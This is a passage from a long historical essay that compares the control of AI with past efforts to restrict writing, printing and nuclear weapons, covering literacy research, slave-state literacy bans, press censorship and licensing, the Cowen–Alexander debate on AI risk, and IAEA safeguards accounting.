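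The broadest test so far is *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025), which covers 868 cultures. Opie and Atkinson placed the cultures on a family tree of languages, to avoid counting related peoples as separate cases when they may have inherited both taxes and writing from one ancestor. They then estimated the order in which traits had appeared along the tree's branches. Grain growing probably came before states and predicted later taxation. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, which fits the idea that officials adopted it to record taxes. Intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause.

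Opie and Atkinson warn that the causal reading depends on their model's assumptions and that some of the samples are small. If they have the order right, rulers already had the power to take grain before they had writing, and writing let them use it more thoroughly. Writing also spread beyond rulers. By about 1900 BC, Assyrian merchants trading in Anatolia were writing thousands of private letters and contracts.

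### What literacy does to minds

In 1963, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt took a more hopeful view than Plato of writing's effect on minds. They argued that alphabetic writing had changed how the ancient Greeks reasoned. People who pass on their history by word of mouth adjust it to suit the present without noticing. People with written records can compare two versions and see that they conflict, and Goody and Watt thought this had encouraged scepticism, the writing of history and formal logic.

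Psychologists looked for a similar change in individuals. In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to group pictures and objects that belonged together. Schoolchildren switched more readily between sorting by colour, shape and function than children who didn't attend school, and could more easily explain their choices. Greenfield and Jerome Bruner took this as a sign that writing promotes abstract thinking. But the children who could write were also the ones who went to school, so other parts of their schooling might have caused the difference.

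In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole describe how they separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai of north-western Liberia had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could use it, and they learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. They wrote letters, kept business accounts and listed the gifts that guests brought to funerals. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare people who read only the Vai script with people who had been to school and people who could not read at all. Their fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a review of their 1981 book about it.

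They first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those in the earlier research. People with more years of schooling did better. People who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read. Script readers did slightly better on some tests of analysing language, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But a person's score on one of these language tests hardly predicted their score on another, which would be odd if literacy had given people a single new ability.

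Scribner and Cole then designed a test around letter writing, one of the ways the Vai used their script. A letter writer has to tell an absent reader everything that matters. The researchers taught people a board game in which two players race counters across eight coloured stripes. Each person then explained the game to somebody who had never seen it, once face to face and once in a dictated letter. Men who knew the script gave much more of the necessary information both times. They also nearly always began by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, as Vai letter writers do.

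Reading the script requires a different skill. The script does not mark vowel tones or word breaks, so readers say the syllables aloud in various ways until they form a sentence. Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences that a speaker had split into either words or syllables. Script readers had no advantage with the words, but the most experienced of them did best with the syllables.

The 1981 book also bears on the complaint of King Thamus. Vai men who had learned to recite the Qur'an in Arabic did better than others at recalling a list that grew by one item at a time, similar to how they had memorised verses, but their memories were not better in general.

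These results are strong evidence against the idea that literacy by itself makes a person think abstractly. They are weaker evidence against Goody and Watt's claim, which was about societies over centuries, because a society with libraries can accumulate and correct knowledge even if reading does nothing unusual to any one reader's mind. The Vai also used their script for only a few purposes, and Scribner and Cole expected skills to become more general where people use writing for many different tasks.

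Claims that AI will sharpen or dull people's minds are hard to test for the same reason. A student who copies a chatbot's essay and one who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft use the same technology but practise different skills. Comparing users with non-users would mix these two kinds of use, much as the earlier studies mixed the effects of literacy with those of school.

### The laws of the American slave states

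American slaveholders also distinguished between reading and writing. In 1739, a slave revolt at Stono in South Carolina left 44 enslaved Africans and 21 white people dead. The colony's slave code the next year set a fine of £100 for anyone who taught an enslaved person to write or employed one as a scribe, but it did not forbid teaching them to read.

Jennifer Monaghan's *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* (2000) explains why South Carolina's 1740 code banned teaching enslaved people to write but not to read. An enslaved person who left the plantation had to carry a pass signed by the owner or a responsible employee, and anyone who could write could forge one. Protestants learned the Bible by reading it, and many owners believed that Christianity made people docile. In 1743, the Anglican clergyman Alexander Garden opened a school in Charles Town where an enslaved teacher named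 Harry taught as many as seventy pupils to read. The school was legal and stayed open until 1768.

Slaveholders began to fear reading as well as writing from about 1820, as abolitionist pamphlets arrived from the North. In 1829 David Walker, a free black clothes dealer in Boston, published an *Appeal* for the end of slavery that drew on Genesis, Exodus and the Declaration of Independence. Sixty copies reached Savannah. That December, Georgia banned anyone from teaching black people, enslaved or free, to read or write. Louisiana and North Carolina soon banned such lessons for enslaved people, though North Carolina still allowed them to learn arithmetic.

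Virginia passed its law on 7 April 1831, according to the Zinn Education Project's *Virginia Literacy Ban Enacted*. The law made any meeting to teach free black people reading or writing an unlawful assembly, and it forbade white people to teach enslaved people for pay. That August, four months after the law passed, Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher who knew the Bible well, led a revolt in Virginia that killed 55 white people. The revolt helped to persuade South Carolina to ban reading lessons in 1834. By then five states prohibited teaching enslaved people to read or write under any circumstances. Others, such as Kentucky and Maryland, never did.

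Few white teachers were ever tried. A Virginia jury fined Margaret Douglass one dollar for employing her daughter to teach free black people, but the judge then sent her to jail for a month. Black teachers risked a whipping, and South Carolina promised informers half of any fine. But owners did most of the enforcing, and they could forbid lessons whatever the law was. Maryland had no law against teaching slaves to read, yet Frederick Douglass, later the best-known writer to have escaped from slavery, heard the head of the household where he was enslaved there say that it was unlawful.

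The laws' effectiveness is hard to establish. Estimates put literacy among enslaved people at 5 to 10%, which Monaghan calls a guess at best. The laws were not the only reason it stayed low, since enslaved people had almost no free time and many owners opposed lessons anyway. Owners in North Carolina advertised for 2,661 runaways between 1775 and 1840 and described only 99 of them, or 3.7%, as able to write their own passes, though others may have hidden the skill. No later revolt before the Civil War killed as many white people as Turner's, but patrols, militias and the reprisals after 1831 could explain that even if the literacy laws had no effect.

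Some enslaved people learned to read and write despite the bans. Noah Webster's spelling book was cheap and sold about a million copies a year by the mid-1840s. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Samuel Williams and His World* recounts how white women connected with his family's owners taught Williams to read and write in South Carolina. Douglass gave bread to hungry white boys in return for reading lessons and learned his first written letters from marks on ship timbers. He later taught others in a secret school. He had hoped to write himself a pass, but he escaped with papers lent by a free black sailor, which he could have used without knowing how to write.

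The laws protected slaveholders' property and safety. They also helped protect the claim that black people were incapable of learning, which defenders of slavery used as an excuse. Colette Coleman, writing for the History Channel, notes that educated black people disproved this claim. In 1832, a member of Virginia's lower house boasted that "every avenue by which light might enter" the minds of the enslaved had been closed.

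Slaveholders continued to use writing for account books, bills of sale and notices about runaways. From 1806, Tennessee required every county to keep a written list of freed people, who had to carry a copy of their entry when they travelled outside the county. Lévi-Strauss was therefore partly right that writing can serve the powerful. But if writing had mainly helped slavery, slaveholders would have had little reason to fear enslaved people using it.

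### Punishing forgers and restricting writers

Societies have usually dealt with harmful writing by punishing the harmful act. A Roman law of about 81 BC made it a crime to forge a will, eighteenth-century English judges sentenced forgers to hang, and libel law penalises damaging falsehoods. People also made documents harder to fake. Mesopotamian scribes sometimes enclosed a contract in a clay envelope that repeated its terms, and witnesses pressed their seals into the outside. In a dispute, a judge could break the envelope and compare the two texts. Such measures reduce fraud without stopping anyone from learning to write.

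The slave states used penalties of this kind too. Florida, for example, fined anyone $20 for giving a pass to a slave under somebody else's control. But a penalty was of little use to the owner once the fugitive had reached the North, so legislators wanted to prevent the forgery. Anyone who could write a shopping list could also write a pass, so they could do this only by restricting who learned to write.

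If Howard is right about general-purpose AI models, a government that restricts one in advance has to make the same kind of choice, which is a reason to ask who defines the danger and who keeps access. Such a restriction can still be just. Slaveholders called other people's freedom a danger, whereas nearly everyone would be safer if strangers could not get help with making a pathogen.

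## The printing press: its effects and the attempts to control it

Printing looked easier to control than literacy. Legislators in the slave states had to worry about anyone who might teach a child the alphabet, whereas a press was a heavy machine that sat in a workshop and needed workers, paper and customers.

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Printers cast their type from an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and they kept the recipe secret. When one of his early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to dismantle a press so that the partner's heirs could not learn from it. According to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011), nobody published instructions for casting type until 1540, and a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

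For almost a century, printing had something like a scarce input. It was scarce because few people had the knowledge, but those people could travel. Gutenberg's former apprentices left Mainz to find backers elsewhere, and guilds and governments did little to stop them from opening print shops. By 1500, printers had worked in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

### Presses and the growth of cities

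Economists who looked for printing's effect on the productivity and incomes of whole countries found none. Dittmar compared cities instead, using population as a sign of prosperity because income figures don't exist for most cities of the period. Deaths outnumbered births in cities, so a city grew only if it attracted people.

Between 1500 and 1600, cities that had a press before 1500 grew by about 20 percentage points more than cities that did not. They had shown no significant growth advantage in the century before. But printers went where they could find buyers, so the cities with presses made up 30% of those with population records but held 58% of the urban population. Universities and governments also attracted printers. Dittmar adjusted for these differences, but he could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as how many people could already read.

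Distance from Mainz offers a way round this problem. Most early printers had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and they spread outwards from the city. A town near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press than a similar town far away, for a reason unrelated to its own prospects. Economists call such a source of variation an instrument. They use it to calculate:

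effect of a press = (change in growth with distance) ÷ (change in the chance of a press with distance)

In Dittmar's data, a town 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was about 6 percentage points less likely to have an early press and grew about 0.03 less on a logarithmic scale. If distance affected growth only through presses, a press must have added 0.03 ÷ 0.06, or 0.5, to a town's growth on that scale. Dittmar's unrounded figure is 0.58, or 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century.

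The method's weak point is its assumption that distance from Mainz affected town growth only through the press. If towns near Mainz had some other advantage after 1500, the estimate would include that advantage in the effect of the press. Dittmar found that distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing, and that distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg gave no significant result. These checks are reassuring, but the estimate is still very imprecise. With a standard error of 0.29, it is compatible with anything from about 1% extra growth to more than 200%.

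The gain was also concentrated in ports. Among other cities, Dittmar found only a small and statistically insignificant advantage for those with presses. His main sample contained 16 ports with early presses, which is a small number. He thinks ports gained most because print taught people how to trade. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into commerce, and hundreds of merchants' manuals followed. Books were heavy and easily damaged, so people in a printing city had better access to them. In the late sixteenth century, transporting a book about 360 kilometres added a fifth to its price.

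Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century. This assumes that printing cities did not grow at the expense of others, although the migrants they attracted came from elsewhere. In a simple comparison, their advantage had shrunk to 7 percentage points by 1800, and German printing cities had fallen behind. Dittmar attributes much of the German decline to religious war, which print had helped cause.

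### Printing and the Reformation

In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor at Wittenberg, attacked the Catholic Church's trade in indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins. Over the next three years he published 30 works, which sold more than 300,000 copies. Preachers read such pamphlets aloud, so people who could not read heard them too.

In *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the economist Jared Rubin found that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 9.4 percentage points in 1560 and 11.0 points in 1600, after adjusting for bishops, universities, population, region and the distances from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zurich. He found no clear effect in 1530. Without these adjustments, cities with presses were slightly less likely to become Protestant. The Church was one of the printers' best customers, and many presses were in bishops'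 cities, where the Reformation met most resistance.

When Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument, the estimated effects became far larger, at 52.1 points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. The published article, Rubin (2014), gives at least 29 points for 1600. Rubin attributes the increase to factors that the ordinary adjustments miss, such as early literacy, which attracted printers but often went with a strong Church. That is possible, but an increase this large would also appear if distance from Mainz affected religion in some way other than through printing. A different statistical method in Rubin's appendix gives weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 is slightly negative, though not statistically significant. Rubin and Dittmar also disagree about the instrument, since distance from Mainz predicts sixteenth-century growth in Dittmar's cities but not in Rubin's.

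Print very probably helped the Reformation in its first years, when pamphlets were the reformers' main way of reaching strangers, but how much it helped is much less certain. The Reformation contributed to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which was partly a war between Catholics and Protestants and killed millions of people. At least some of those deaths count among print's indirect effects, which makes the comparison between AI and print less comforting.

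### A handbook for witch-hunters

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. People had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on this scale. The change came partly from theologians, who began to describe witches as a conspiracy in league with the devil, and may also have come partly from print.

In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, or "The Hammer of Evil-Doers". It combined the new theory of witchcraft with instructions for finding, interrogating and convicting witches, and it encouraged judges to use torture and accept hearsay. Kramer wrote for both secular and Church courts. Nuremberg's council was consulting the book by 1489, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s.

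Sociologists tested the connection by following 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German-speaking states, from 1400 to 1650. About a quarter of the cities held a witch trial in that period. The sociologists compared the date of each city's first trial with recent editions of the *Malleus*, recent trials elsewhere and the city's position on the trade routes. When the number of editions in the previous ten years rose from about one to nearly three, the odds of a first trial rose by about 30%, but the absolute increase was small because those odds were very low in any given year. Trials in nearby cities and trade links with other well-connected cities also made a first trial more likely.

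The evidence on the book itself is weaker than this figure suggests. The number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so it can't separate the book's influence from other changes across the region. Cities close to where the *Malleus* was printed were no more likely to start trials. That may only mean that the book circulated widely, but more trials near the places of printing would have been the most convincing evidence of its influence. Printers might also have been responding to an existing demand for persecution, although only five of the nine cities that printed the book have any recorded trials.

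Religious conflict is the main rival explanation. German History in Documents and Images' *Witch Trials and Confessional Conflicts (1300-1850)* (2025) maps the largest concentrations of trials in regions where Catholics and Protestants competed most fiercely. The two explanations are compatible, because officials who already feared religious enemies would have been more willing to believe Kramer.

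The witch trials are a hard case for a policy of leaving the technology alone and punishing harmful uses, because the people who used Kramer's book to kill were the magistrates who would normally do the punishing. Checking books before publication would probably not have helped either. The *Malleus* carried a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from theologians at the University of Cologne, though some historians suspect Kramer of forging part of the endorsement. Eight years earlier, the pope had authorised the university's rector to punish people who printed or sold heretical books.

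### Censors in Mainz and Rome

*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2018) recounts that the authorisation of 1479 was among the first papal measures against print, and that German bishops had asked for such measures. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, went further and banned the printing or sale of German translations from Latin and Greek unless his appointed scholars had approved them. Offenders faced excommunication, the loss of their books and a heavy fine. He argued that German was too poor a language for such works and that uneducated readers would misunderstand scripture.

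His officials checked books before publication, but he could not control every place where people printed in German. German Bibles appeared in Augsburg in 1487 and 1490 and in Lübeck in 1494. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors to stop forbidden printing in the church provinces of Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg, but this did not keep Luther out of print either. Protestant authorities soon had their own censors. Zurich's council took control of the city's printers in 1523, according to Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Banned books and censorship*.

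Censors at first dealt with individual books or authors as they noticed them, but from the 1540s they compiled lists. The University of Paris issued one in 1544, with royal authority, and the University of Louvain followed in 1546. The first Roman Index of Forbidden Books, in 1559, condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half of these contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and many scholars thought the Index too strict. A revised Index in 1564 added general rules, including a requirement that Church officials approve books before printing. The Church continued to issue the Index until the twentieth century and abolished it in 1966.

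Rome claimed that the Index applied everywhere, but it depended on local rulers to enforce it. Bavaria, Portugal and what is now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules. France and most of Germany did not, and Spain's Inquisition kept its own lists. According to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*, forbidden books therefore circulated secretly or were published in places the censors could not reach. Printers who cooperated could prosper. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, for example, published more than forty editions of one officially approved prayer book.

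### What the bans did to authors and printers

Becker and colleagues tested whether the bans worked. They matched the lists of forbidden authors with a catalogue of all known books printed in Europe up to 1650. They then compared the change in how often printers published an author after a ban with the change over the same period for authors who were not banned. This comparison accounts for permanent differences between authors, such as fame, and for changes that affected all books, such as a war or a paper shortage.

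After the Paris list of 1544, the number of books by forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to books by other authors. A relative fall can exaggerate the absolute one. Suppose printers had been producing 100 books a year by each group, then cut the forbidden authors to 40 and used the spare capacity to print 60 more books by permitted ones. Books by forbidden authors would have fallen by 60%, but by 75% relative to the others. Forbidden books were also more likely to carry false details or be burned, so the catalogue probably misses more of them. Even allowing for both problems, such a large fall is unlikely to have been an illusion.

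The bans did wider harm. Becker and colleagues found that cities whose printers defied the bans attracted more famous people than cities whose printers complied. CAGE Research Centre (2022), summarizing the same research, says that censorship encouraged creative people to leave for places that resisted it. Some of those places may have attracted them anyway, because a city rich or independent enough to defy the Church had other advantages.

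In Venice, where there was little censorship until 1547, the printers most affected by the Inquisition moved away from literature in Italian and became more reluctant to publish new and living authors. Economists who modelled Italian scholarship over a longer period estimate that censorship lowered the average scholar's output by about a third on a logarithmic scale. Half of the loss came from books readers could no longer get, and the rest came from talented people choosing safer subjects. They also estimate that banning only 19% of unorthodox books was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from about half to a quarter over two centuries. Censors can therefore have a large effect without catching most offenders, but much of that effect is on work they did not mean to ban.

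### Licensing the press in England

England's rulers left much of the enforcement to the printing trade. In 1557 Queen Mary gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. After that, only its members and people with special royal permission could print. Bishops and royal officials read manuscripts before publication, while the Company could search premises and seize illegal books and presses. In return, a member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it, with no time limit.

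The Crown thus had inspectors it did not need to pay, and the Company had a monopoly to protect. Determined opponents still found ways to print. In 1588 and 1589 Puritans attacked the bishops in satirical pamphlets under the name Martin Marprelate. They moved their secret press from house to house until the authorities caught the printers near Manchester. Other printers broke the rules for profit, such as John Wolfe, who pirated books that belonged to privileged members until the Company admitted him. It later employed him to hunt illegal presses.

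This system collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the royal court that had enforced it. Parliament introduced its own licensing two years later, and after the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored much of the old arrangement. The Act confined printing to London, York, Oxford and Cambridge, and aimed to reduce the number of master printers in London to twenty. Judges had to approve law books, a secretary of state approved works on history and politics, and senior churchmen approved theology and much else. In 1664 the printer John Twyn was executed for treason for printing a book that defended rebellion. Unlicensed pamphlets still kept appearing. In 1677 the poet Andrew Marvell published an attack on the government with a title page that falsely gave Amsterdam as the place of printing.

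The Licensing Act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons declined to renew it. The philosopher John Locke had complained that the Stationers' monopoly left scholars with poor and expensive editions of Latin classics. The Commons gave the Lords mostly similar practical reasons, such as fees, delays, monopoly and the searching of houses, and said little about freedom of speech.

Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. Publishing was still dangerous. The government prosecuted authors and printers for seditious libel, and in 1719 it had an eighteen-year-old printer, John Matthews, hanged for treason over a pamphlet. But it had to wait until a text appeared and then persuade a court, rather than block publication in advance, which lawyers now call prior restraint.

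The end of licensing also removed the legal backing for the booksellers' monopoly. They asked Parliament to bring licensing back, and when that failed they asked for a law to protect property in books. The Statute of Anne, in force from 1710, gave the sole right to print a new book to its author or whoever bought the right, for fourteen years. An author still alive at the end of that term could have another fourteen. Books already in print were protected for twenty-one years. No official read the contents, and owners enforced their rights by suing. Printers in Dublin, where the statute did not apply, sold cheap reprints. Readers in Britain paid higher prices for a limited time, instead of indefinitely as under the old register.

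Howard fears that licences for AI developers would strengthen the biggest companies. The Stationers are a precedent, because they policed the trade in their own interest. The English example is less useful for judging whether a government can safely do without licences. Parliament could let the Act lapse and see what happened, because no single pamphlet could do irreparable damage before a court or a later Parliament responded.

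### Arabic type in the Ottoman Empire

Presses operated in the Ottoman Empire by the early sixteenth century, although it is the usual example of a state that kept printing out. Jewish refugees from Spain printed in Hebrew in Constantinople, and Armenians and Greeks later set up presses there too. In 1588 Sultan Murad III protected European merchants who were importing books in Arabic script. Many accounts say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, but these claims come from European writers, and no text of either decree survives.

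Ottoman Muslims began printing in Arabic script only in the 1720s. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, to open a press in Constantinople for dictionaries, history, science and other secular subjects. The empire's chief religious authority approved, and religious scholars checked the proofs. Müteferrika produced 17 works by 1742, mostly in editions of 500 to 1,000 copies. Scribes, who had a livelihood and a respected art to defend, continued to copy religious texts by hand.

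Lack of permission was probably not the only obstacle to printing. Arabic letters join up and change shape, so a printer needed several hundred different pieces of type. Few people could read, so demand may have been low, in which case the delay did less harm than critics of the sultans suppose. But the harm was much greater if printing would have created its own readers, as schoolbooks did in Europe. Dittmar's results can't settle this because they come from European towns with a ready market for commercial handbooks.

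### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The economist Tyler Cowen used the history of printing to argue against halting AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He says that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what it would change. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests that it contributed to the wars of religion. He would still choose to have it "in a heartbeat". He argues that AI is equally unpredictable, so any specific forecast is unlikely to come true, including that AI will destroy humanity. He also argues that people who debate such a disaster at length become more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to imagine than the many ways a society might hold together.

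Cowen's history is roughly right but too sweeping. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz worried that ordinary people would read religious works in German and draw their own conclusions, and 32 years later Luther's readers began to do so. The archbishop had identified a real risk, but his remedy did not prevent it, and he did not foresee the wars, newspapers or science that followed.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would relax just because they didn't know what it would do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't make the danger small either, because the possibilities need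 not be equally likely and a clever person can always add more.

Alexander has the better argument here, because someone who doesn't know the outcome shouldn't be confident of either disaster or safety. But his rule that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50% is also doubtful. The answer depends on how someone words the question, just as the 1% depends on how someone draws up the list. His estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction needs separate support, which he doesn't provide in the post.

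A defender of Cowen could instead appeal to the record of past inventions. Alexander considers the argument that humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming and has survived them all. He answers that more intelligent species replaced human ancestors about a dozen times, and that using this record instead gives a risk near 100%. He doesn't claim that this comparison is better, but he argues that a record proves little until someone explains why it is the right one to use.

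Even taken at face value, humanity's survival of the printing press and other past inventions is poor evidence that it will survive every new technology. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 3% risk of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 5% (0.97^100), which is unlikely but not absurd. The record also has the same survivorship problem as Makrehchi's list of past upheavals, because survivors would find no extinction in it whether the risk had been tiny or large. A better reason to think print was never likely to end humanity is that it could do harm only through its readers, who disagreed with one another.

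Cowen makes another argument, which Alexander neither quotes nor answers. He says the unusual stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not bring safety. A society that refused AI would still face wars, rivals and other dangers, without AI's help with them. This is a fair point against comparing AI with a world that has no other risks. It doesn't show that developers should go as fast as they can, and Cowen himself supports AI safety work and has helped fund it.

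Rules that expire have some merit when nobody can foresee what a technology will do. Parliament first passed the Licensing Act for only two years, so its members had to keep deciding whether it was worth keeping. The Index had no expiry date, and it lasted for more than three centuries after Galileo was condemned.

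## Nuclear weapons: control through materials, inspection and treaty

Printing spread with the people who knew how to cast type, but building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material as well as knowledge, and producing that material takes an industry. Uranium is the only practical starting point. Fewer than one in a hundred of its atoms are uranium-235, the kind a bomb can use. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1% heavier, so an enrichment plant has to sort the atoms by weight many times over. The other route is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. A reprocessing plant then has to extract it from spent fuel so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control.

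The American wartime project spent about $1.9 billion. More than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, and about 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. One enrichment building at Oak Ridge was half a mile long. Anyone repeating the effort would need ore, electricity, special equipment and thousands of workers, which other governments had some chance of noticing.

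### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to work out how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and three business executives. The group wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

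The consultants were hopeful because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Thorium, a similar metal, could also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium. Geologists expected to find rich deposits of either metal only in special conditions, which limited the places anyone had to watch.

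They predicted that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion of light atoms on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did it in a hydrogen bomb test in 1952. Their argument still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic explosion to set it off and therefore needs fissile material.

The consultants unanimously rejected the plan they had started with, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so an inspector who found an enrichment plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with it. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants doubted that such dreary work would attract able people. An agency that only policed would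 also fall behind the science, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle it did not know. Each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat as well.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed international ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do all research on explosives. Countries would keep other research and the power reactors that the consultants considered safe, subject to licences and design rules.

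If only the Authority could mine uranium, an inspector who found a mine belonging to anybody else would have proof of a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would not have to follow the ore to find out where it went, as they would if any country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. Finding an illegal mine would also give warning years before a bomb could be built. But the plan required governments to hand over an industry they regarded as vital to their security, and it had to win over the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb.

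### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before controls were in place. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals got no further in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

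Acheson blamed Baruch's changes. He thought the veto clause provoked the Soviet Union for no benefit, since a United Nations vote could not punish a great power that was prepared to fight. Other critics point to the timing, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to an agency in which America's friends had a majority while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Acheson's own covering letter to the 1946 report had left open when American production would stop. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

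The third and probably strongest explanation is that no plan could have worked, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would not have let foreigners inspect it. Baruch's terms made refusal easy, but Gromyko also objected to the international ownership that Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted from the start. We cannot be sure, because nobody offered Stalin a plan with milder terms.

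### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and international ownership was no longer a realistic aim. That December, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The historian Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that this "Atoms for Peace" proposal also served American interests, because it made nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks and drew attention away from its military side.

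The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It promoted nuclear technology and inspected what governments agreed to let it inspect, but it did not own the world's uranium or run the enrichment plants. This was close to the arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had rejected. Promoting nuclear technology also carried a risk, because reactors supplied for peaceful use could make plutonium for weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

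The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, requires most of the world's countries to accept inspections. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, describes a bargain in which the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the five commit themselves to eventual disarmament, and all have a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The two promises are unequal in practice, because inspectors can immediately check whether the other members are keeping theirs, while the five have no deadline for disarming.

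The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Wan (2026) counts 190 members in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A government declares its nuclear sites and the material in them. Inspectors then compare the plant's books with their own measurements. For each period they calculate how much is missing:

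missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of plutonium measured in a plant never exactly matches the amount in its records, even if nobody has diverted any, because some sticks to pipes or ends up in waste and every measurement has an error.

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one weapon. A large reprocessing plant, such as the one Japan designed for Rokkasho, can separate 8 tonnes a year. If its measurements are accurate to within 1%, the year's total is uncertain by 80 kg, enough for ten weapons.

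Inspectors can't solve this by raising the alarm whenever 8 kg seems to be missing, because they would then raise it in nearly half of the years when nothing was taken. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of random error, and the agency will tolerate a false alarm only one year in twenty, it has to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. The chance of an alarm would then be about 6% if somebody had taken 8 kg, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for some 33 weapons, before the chance of an alarm reached 95%.

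Monthly accounting helps because a month's plutonium is about 670 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But a patient thief could take less than 1 kg a month, and a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every time, so the errors add up. In 2003 Japan announced that a smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai was 206 kg short after 25 years. Officials later attributed most of the shortfall to plutonium that had gone into waste, had decayed, or had never been in the fuel.

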